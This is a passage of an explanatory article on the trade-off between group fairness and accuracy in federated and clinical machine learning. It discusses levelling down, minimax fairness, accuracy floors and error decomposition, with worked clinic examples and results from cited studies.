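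By these figures, adding fairness between groups lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. It lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on COMPAS and 3.0 on data about bank customers. But in a separate comparison on the same data, Su and colleagues give mFairFL an accuracy of 85.3%, with almost the same unevenness between participants. If that figure applies, accuracy did not fall. Their results for FairFed are also nine points below those of Duan and colleagues on the same dataset, and 75.6% is about what a model gets by predicting a low income for everybody, which also satisfies equalized odds. The implementation and the way researchers divide the data can evidently matter as much as the method.

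More recent work, such as *FedFACT* by Zhang and colleagues, has mostly set aside equal accuracy across communities and combined fairness between groups over the whole network with fairness within each institution. For this combination, Duan and colleagues (2025) report that their method loses less accuracy than earlier methods and uses 20% less communication and 33% less computing.

Surveys also treat the two original aims separately. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes similar performance across participants as the field's dominant definition of performance fairness, and lists equal opportunity and related criteria under a separate heading. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) makes the same division.

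## Who loses when accuracy is made equal, and what are the alternatives?

A network can reach equal accuracy by improving decisions in the worst-served community, by worsening them in the others, or by some of both. Most experiments report average accuracy and the accuracy gap, but these two figures don't show which of these happened. In the harshest of the skin-image tests, one community gained 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other four lost 10 to 61.

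### The levelling-down objection

Suppose two clinics, North and South, each have 1,000 patients and share a classifier that is 90% accurate at North and 70% accurate at South. The clinics can meet accuracy parity by reversing a randomly chosen quarter of North's decisions. Of those 250 decisions, 225 were correct and 25 were wrong, so North ends up with 200 more errors and an accuracy of 70%, while nothing changes for South's patients.

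Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The levelling-down objection uses such cases to argue against the view that equality is good in itself. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1995 work for this argument.

1. If equality is good in itself, a change that makes groups more equal is an improvement in at least one respect.
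2. Levelling down makes groups more equal.
3. Levelling down makes no group better off and makes one worse off, so it is not an improvement in any respect.
4. Equality is therefore not good in itself.

The disputed step is the inference that nothing has improved because no group is better off.

Methods that adjust decisions after training are prone to levelling down because they add no new information. If the classifier already makes the most accurate decisions it can at each clinic, adjusting them cannot raise accuracy at either, so equal accuracy means at most South's 70% at both. Equal opportunity leaves more room to help a badly served group, since a lower cut-off can find more of its ill members, but it also causes more false alarms. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, consider random corrections ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such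 as scoring how severely ill a patient is.

### How often fairness methods level down

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) cites Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell's (2023) observation that fairness methods often reduce harm to one group while increasing it for others. It distinguishes this from losses that scarcity makes unavoidable. If a clinic has 100 appointments, giving ten more to one group takes ten from another. Leaving ten appointments empty to make the groups' rates match is avoidable waste.

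The strongest experimental evidence comes from image recognition. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "eyeglasses", with sex as the protected attribute. They compared networks trained with seven kinds of fairness method against the same networks trained without one, and averaged the results over 13 labels. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both sexes. All but one also lowered the true positive rate (TPR), which equal opportunity requires to be equal across groups.

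Their explanation is that a large neural network fits its training images almost perfectly. Its error on those images is close to zero for both sexes, so it already meets an equal-error condition there and has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images. A fairness term can still disturb training, for instance by adding noise to the updates, and a worse classifier often has a smaller gap.

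Zietlow and colleagues add that fairness papers usually report overall accuracy and a measure of the gap between groups. When both fall, this looks like a reasonable trade-off, even if accuracy has also fallen for the worst-served group.

Levelling down also happens outside the laboratory, though the evidence concerns exposure to advertisements rather than accuracy. Under a legal settlement, Meta built a system called VRS to even out who sees certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested it with real ads. VRS reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. The settlement's metrics do not prevent this drop. Earlier simulations had pointed to this risk and suggested requiring that the total number of ad views not decrease.

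### Replies in defence of equality

Many egalitarians agree that the network should not worsen decisions at North, but still hold that equality matters in itself. They reply that a change can be better in one respect and worse overall. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point to the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, who defend equality as the best account of justice, even when it requires levelling down, before weighing justice against other values. On this view, reversing North's decisions would make the network slightly more just but its medical care much worse.

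Another reply starts from the reasons an inequality can be bad. The philosopher Martin O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we can't settle how far principles of equality should reach without an account of the different ways in which unequal distributions can be bad. A gap between clinics might make South's residents feel like second-class patients. Equal accuracy might ease that feeling, but if it were achieved by making the other clinic less accurate, South's residents would be misdiagnosed as often as before. Or the network might have a duty to take equal care over both clinics. We could say it had breached that duty without claiming that 70% accuracy at both clinics is a better outcome. If the network had taken equal care and still found South's illnesses harder to predict, it would not have breached the duty.

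Hertweck and colleagues interpret fairness criteria differently. Any real system will deviate from what a theory of justice requires for each person. Comparing groups tests whether the deviations fall more heavily on one of them, which may be a sign of structural injustice. In their examples, a teacher who marks down only the students of one group fails this test, while a bank clerk who grants loans by tossing a coin passes it, even though many people who would repay get no loan. It is therefore also necessary to test how far people are from receiving what they should. Levelling down makes groups more equal by making that second result worse.

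This does not settle what to do when the tests conflict. Hertweck and colleagues suggest, as one option, choosing the best system among those that pass the comparison between groups. If the network can only adjust its existing decisions, that means 70% accuracy at both clinics, which is the outcome criticized in the objection. They also write that imposing a fairness rule seems unreasonable when it may worsen every group's prospects and the groups themselves refuse it.

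A practical defence of parity is that it gives whoever runs the classifier more reason to invest in the community whose accuracy is harder to raise. Suppose North has 9,000 patients and South, the harder community, has 1,000. Without a fairness rule, raising South's accuracy by one percentage point produces ten more correct decisions. Strict parity holds North's accuracy down to South's level, so the same improvement lets North's rise by a point as well and produces 100 more correct decisions in total.

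The pressure works only if the operator can improve South's service and will not close it instead. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) analyses a similar problem in a mathematical model of buyers and sellers of training data. Where the potential value is small for all groups, imposing a fairness rule from the start can prevent the market from forming, which leaves the groups it was meant to help with less data and lower accuracy. Under more favourable conditions those groups gain, and the cost to everyone else shrinks as a share of what they earn. The pressure also leaves patients at North worse off until South improves.

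### Why accuracy differs between groups

Whether South can improve depends on why its accuracy is low. Chen and colleagues split each group's average error into three parts.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make, because the recorded variables don't determine the outcome.
- Bias is the error that arises because the typical model of the chosen kind differs from the best rule.
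- Variance is the error that arises because the model would have come out differently with another sample of training records.

For yes-or-no decisions, the formula gives noise and variance weights that can be negative, since an unstable model is sometimes right by accident. With those weights included, the gap between two groups is

|difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|.

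Invented figures for North and South show what this means in practice.

| Part of the error (percentage points) | North | South | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2 | 10 | More training records |
| Bias | 2 | 8 | A model that fits South better |
| Noise | 6 | 12 | New variables |
| Total error | 10 | 30 | |

With enough records and a flexible enough model, the error would fall to 6% at North and 12% at South. That would shrink the gap from 20 points to 6 and make the model more accurate at both clinics, so there would be no trade-off between equality and accuracy.

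The remaining six points come from a difference in noise. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors only if somebody measures more about people or the model departs from the best possible rule. The best possible rule has no bias and no variance, so its gap is exactly the difference in noise. Unless the network can record something new that predicts illness at South, it has to accept the gap or add errors at North.

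The remedies can also work against one another. A separate model for each group should reduce bias, but in preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues it raised the error for both groups, because each model had fewer records to learn from. To find the source of error, a developer can estimate variance by retraining on random samples of the records. Noise is much harder to estimate when there are many variables, but two models trained on the same data share the same noise, so comparing them shows which has less bias.

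Chen and colleagues studied the gaps in error rates between men and women in the Adult income data, which covers 32,561 people. Their model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, and wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of low-earning men and 3.3% of low-earning women. Increasing the training records from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in misses by 40%. They extrapolated that unlimited records of the same kind would shrink that gap to about four points but leave the false positive gap at about eight. Noise is a plausible reason, since one method estimated it at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women.

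Adding new variables might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, compared with 54.3% and 46.1% in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting the managerial category into finer ones.

They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients among the five ethnic groups, though they made up only 3.4% of the total, so a small share of the records does not always mean poor accuracy. Black patients died at nearly the same rate as Hispanic patients, but the error for them was very different. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the ethnic groups, which suggests where a hospital should look for more records or more informative tests.

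This evidence for collecting more data is indirect. Chen and colleagues varied how much of their existing data they used and extrapolated from the results, but did not gather new records to see whether the gaps closed. They also did not address errors in the labels.

### What the alternatives guarantee

Several rules are less demanding than exact parity. Suppose that the network must use one of three models at both clinics, which are again the same size. Model A is 90% accurate at North and 70% at South, model B 86% and 73%, and model C 78% and 75%. The network may also reverse some decisions at random. The table gives the most accurate choice that each rule allows, except for minimax, where it gives the choice with the highest accuracy at the worst-served clinic.

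| Rule | Choice | North | South | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| At least 72% at each clinic | B | 86% | 73% | 79.5% |
| Gap of at most 10 points | B, some of North's decisions reversed | 83% | 73% | 78% |
| Minimax | C | 78% | 75% | 76.5% |
| Exact parity | C, some of North's decisions reversed | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Minimax fairness, which Martinez and colleagues (2020) and Diana and colleagues (2021) developed, makes the largest group error as small as possible:

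minimise, over all available classifiers, the largest P(Ŷ ≠ Y | group g).

Their methods retrain the model with more weight on the groups with high errors. Minimax picks the classifier whose lowest group accuracy is highest, so the worst-served group can never do worse than under exact parity, where all groups share the same accuracy. But minimax favors the worst-served group however small its gain. In the example, moving from model B to model C gives South two more correct decisions per 100 patients and North eight fewer. If South's error is mostly noise, North may lose a lot of accuracy while South gains almost none.

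*Resource-constrained Fairness* notes that minimax also assumes harm comes only from inaccuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues' alternative, levelling up, can count not being selected as a harm. They would set a minimum rate for each group without requiring the rates to be equal. A classifier can easily meet a minimum on the TPR alone by saying yes to everybody, so there must also be a limit on false positives or on the number of yes decisions.

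An accuracy floor guarantees each clinic an acceptable level and allows any gap between clinics above it. Someone has to choose the floor, and it is possible that no model will meet it. Zietlow and colleagues accept this, writing that a developer should deploy a model only if the error for its worst-served group is low enough. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* gives each group its own floor and combines these floors with equality, which makes levelling down impossible. But if the floors are set at current accuracies, the rule also forbids model B, which raises South's accuracy by three points and lowers North's by four.

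A tolerated gap guarantees only that the communities' accuracies are close to each other. In the example, it makes the network worsen decisions at North that the accuracy floor would leave unchanged, although South's accuracy is the same under both rules. A larger tolerance makes this less likely but protects South less.

The choice of rule affects who receives a service as well as how accurate it is. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models a decision-maker who accepts people whose scores pass a cut-off and gives fairness some weight. Giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate under a Rawlsian rule, which favours the worst-off group, but it can lower the advantaged group's rate under a rule that favours equality.

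Better data for the worst-served community changes which models can be built. Zietlow and colleagues recommend testing a model on records it was not trained on, finding the worst-served group, gathering more data for that group, and repeating. They simulated the extra data with artificial images, each made by blending a photograph with similar ones that had the same label.

With 10,000 training images and two groups, men and women, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose only from 85.7% to 85.9%, and the equal opportunity gap, the difference in true positive rates, widened from 23.2 points to 25.0. With 160,000 images and four groups defined by sex and true label, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the equal opportunity gap fell from 22.0 points to 12.3, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In the second case, as in Gender Shades, everyone in a group has the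 same true label, so raising the lowest accuracy tends to narrow the equal opportunity gap. Getting better data takes time and money, and there is no guarantee in advance that it will help.

The last alternative is to drop one of the two criteria, depending on which error does more harm. If a missed illness is much worse than an unneeded appointment, equal opportunity protects the patients most at risk of harm, and the network can let accuracy vary between communities. Where neither answer is a benefit and both errors do equal harm, as in choosing between two diagnoses, accuracy parity is the better criterion to keep. If false alarms do the damage, as in police searches, neither criterion is enough, and the false positive rate needs its own limit. The gap on the dropped criterion can grow unnoticed, as it did on the income data, so the network should still measure it.

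### Equality inside each institution and overall

Duan and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement of equal accuracy across communities and calculate the minimum accuracy a network must lose for equalized odds to hold both overall and within each institution.

Their method allows any number of labels, such as several skin conditions. For each label, the classifier must correctly label the same share of people with that true label in both protected groups, within a tolerance. With two labels, this is equalized odds. With more, the criterion ignores which wrong label people get, so the classifier could mistake melanomas for harmless moles more often in one group than in the other, as long as it recognises melanoma equally often in both.

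The theory runs in three steps.

1. A model gives each person a score r(y) for every label, which is the probability that the label is correct. The decision is the label with the largest θ(y) × r(y), where the weights θ play the part of cut-offs.
2. Varying the weights traces the best combinations of correct-label rates that each protected group can reach in each institution. With two labels this is a ROC curve, and with more it is a surface.
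3. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of these rates, and the fairness conditions are limits on differences between such sums. The region under each surface has no dents, so a computer can find the most accurate point that meets all the conditions.

The experiments used the simpler shape, built from ordinary decisions and random labels, instead of this surface, so the measured losses may be larger than the true minimum.

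Duan and colleagues tested a different criterion on each of three datasets. Every figure in the table is an average of five runs, and the tolerance was one percentage point at both levels.

| | Income (Adult) | Health insurance | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Equal share of yes decisions | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
| Institutions | PhDs and others | 50 states | Five age bands |
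| Protected attribute | Sex | Race | Sex |
| Accuracy before | 84.5% | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy, overall condition only | 81.0% | 76.6% | 74.9% |
| Accuracy, inside condition only | 81.0% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy, both conditions | 81.0% | 76.4% | 69.4% |
| Gap inside institutions, before and after both | 28.7 → 3.9 | 10.3 → 4.1 | 42.1 → 11.3 |
| Overall gap, before and after both | 22.6 → 0.3 | 6.2 → 0.1 | 19.8 → 5.6 |

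On skin images, requiring equality across the network lowered accuracy by half a point, while requiring it within each age band lowered it by almost six. Adding the network-wide requirement to the narrower one barely lowered accuracy further on any dataset.

The gaps on skin images stayed far above the tolerance, probably because few images remain for each combination of age band, sex and diagnosis. The loss of accuracy on these images is also larger than it looks, because 69.4% accuracy is probably little better than labelling every image a mole.

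Duan and colleagues then varied how evenly women were spread over the five age-based communities. They measured the share of the initial accuracy lost when they tightened both limits from 30 points to five.

| Share of women in the five communities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 40% in each | 5.5% |
| 20% to 60% | 7.9% |
| 10% to 90% | 8.1% |

With the limit within communities set at five points, tightening the overall limit did not reduce accuracy when every community had the same share of women, but reduced it by 2.5% of its initial value in the most uneven case. This fits the algebra for overlapping groups, where equality within communities produces overall equality if the protected groups are spread evenly.

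On the income data, this method was 81.0% accurate, while four earlier methods ranged from 77.0% to 79.7%. On the insurance data, three of the four were as accurate as this method but had larger gaps. Institutions can also protect patients' privacy by adding random noise to the statistics they send. With the strongest protection tested, accuracy on the income data stayed at about 81.5%, but the gaps grew from under two points to more than seven.

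### How large is the trade-off?

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) concluded from case studies in public policy that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is negligible in practice. In federated learning, the reported trade-off ranges from about one percentage point to more than 30. These findings are compatible because they concern different fairness criteria and different kinds of decision.

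In the policy studies, an agency could help only a fixed number of people, and the researchers equalised the TPR by giving each group its own cut-off. Suppose such an agency can help 100 people and must replace ten members of one group with ten of another to make the rates equal. Only people near the cut-offs change places. If those who leave the list have a 52% chance of needing help and those who join have a 48% chance, the list contains 0.4 fewer people in need on average. Reversing decisions at random ignores the scores, so it leaves more people in need off the list.

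Accuracy parity offers no similar exchange with so little loss. Lowering a clinic's accuracy by ten points means a net ten more wrong decisions per 100 patients, whichever decisions are changed. If each community already has the most accurate decisions available, the loss is small only when their accuracy was nearly equal to begin with or the rule allows a large gap.

Chen and colleagues argue that trading accuracy for fairness makes sense only when the model is close to the best possible and no further variables can be measured. Until then, improving the model or the data can both raise accuracy and narrow the gap, and a reported trade-off may only reflect too few records. Some small losses, such as those on the readmission data, are also uninformative.

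The loss will be large if a network insists on exact parity when its worst-served clinic treats patients with less predictable illnesses and doctors there have nothing further to measure. An accuracy floor or a wide tolerance for differences would avoid most of the loss, and South's patients would get decisions as accurate as the network can make them.
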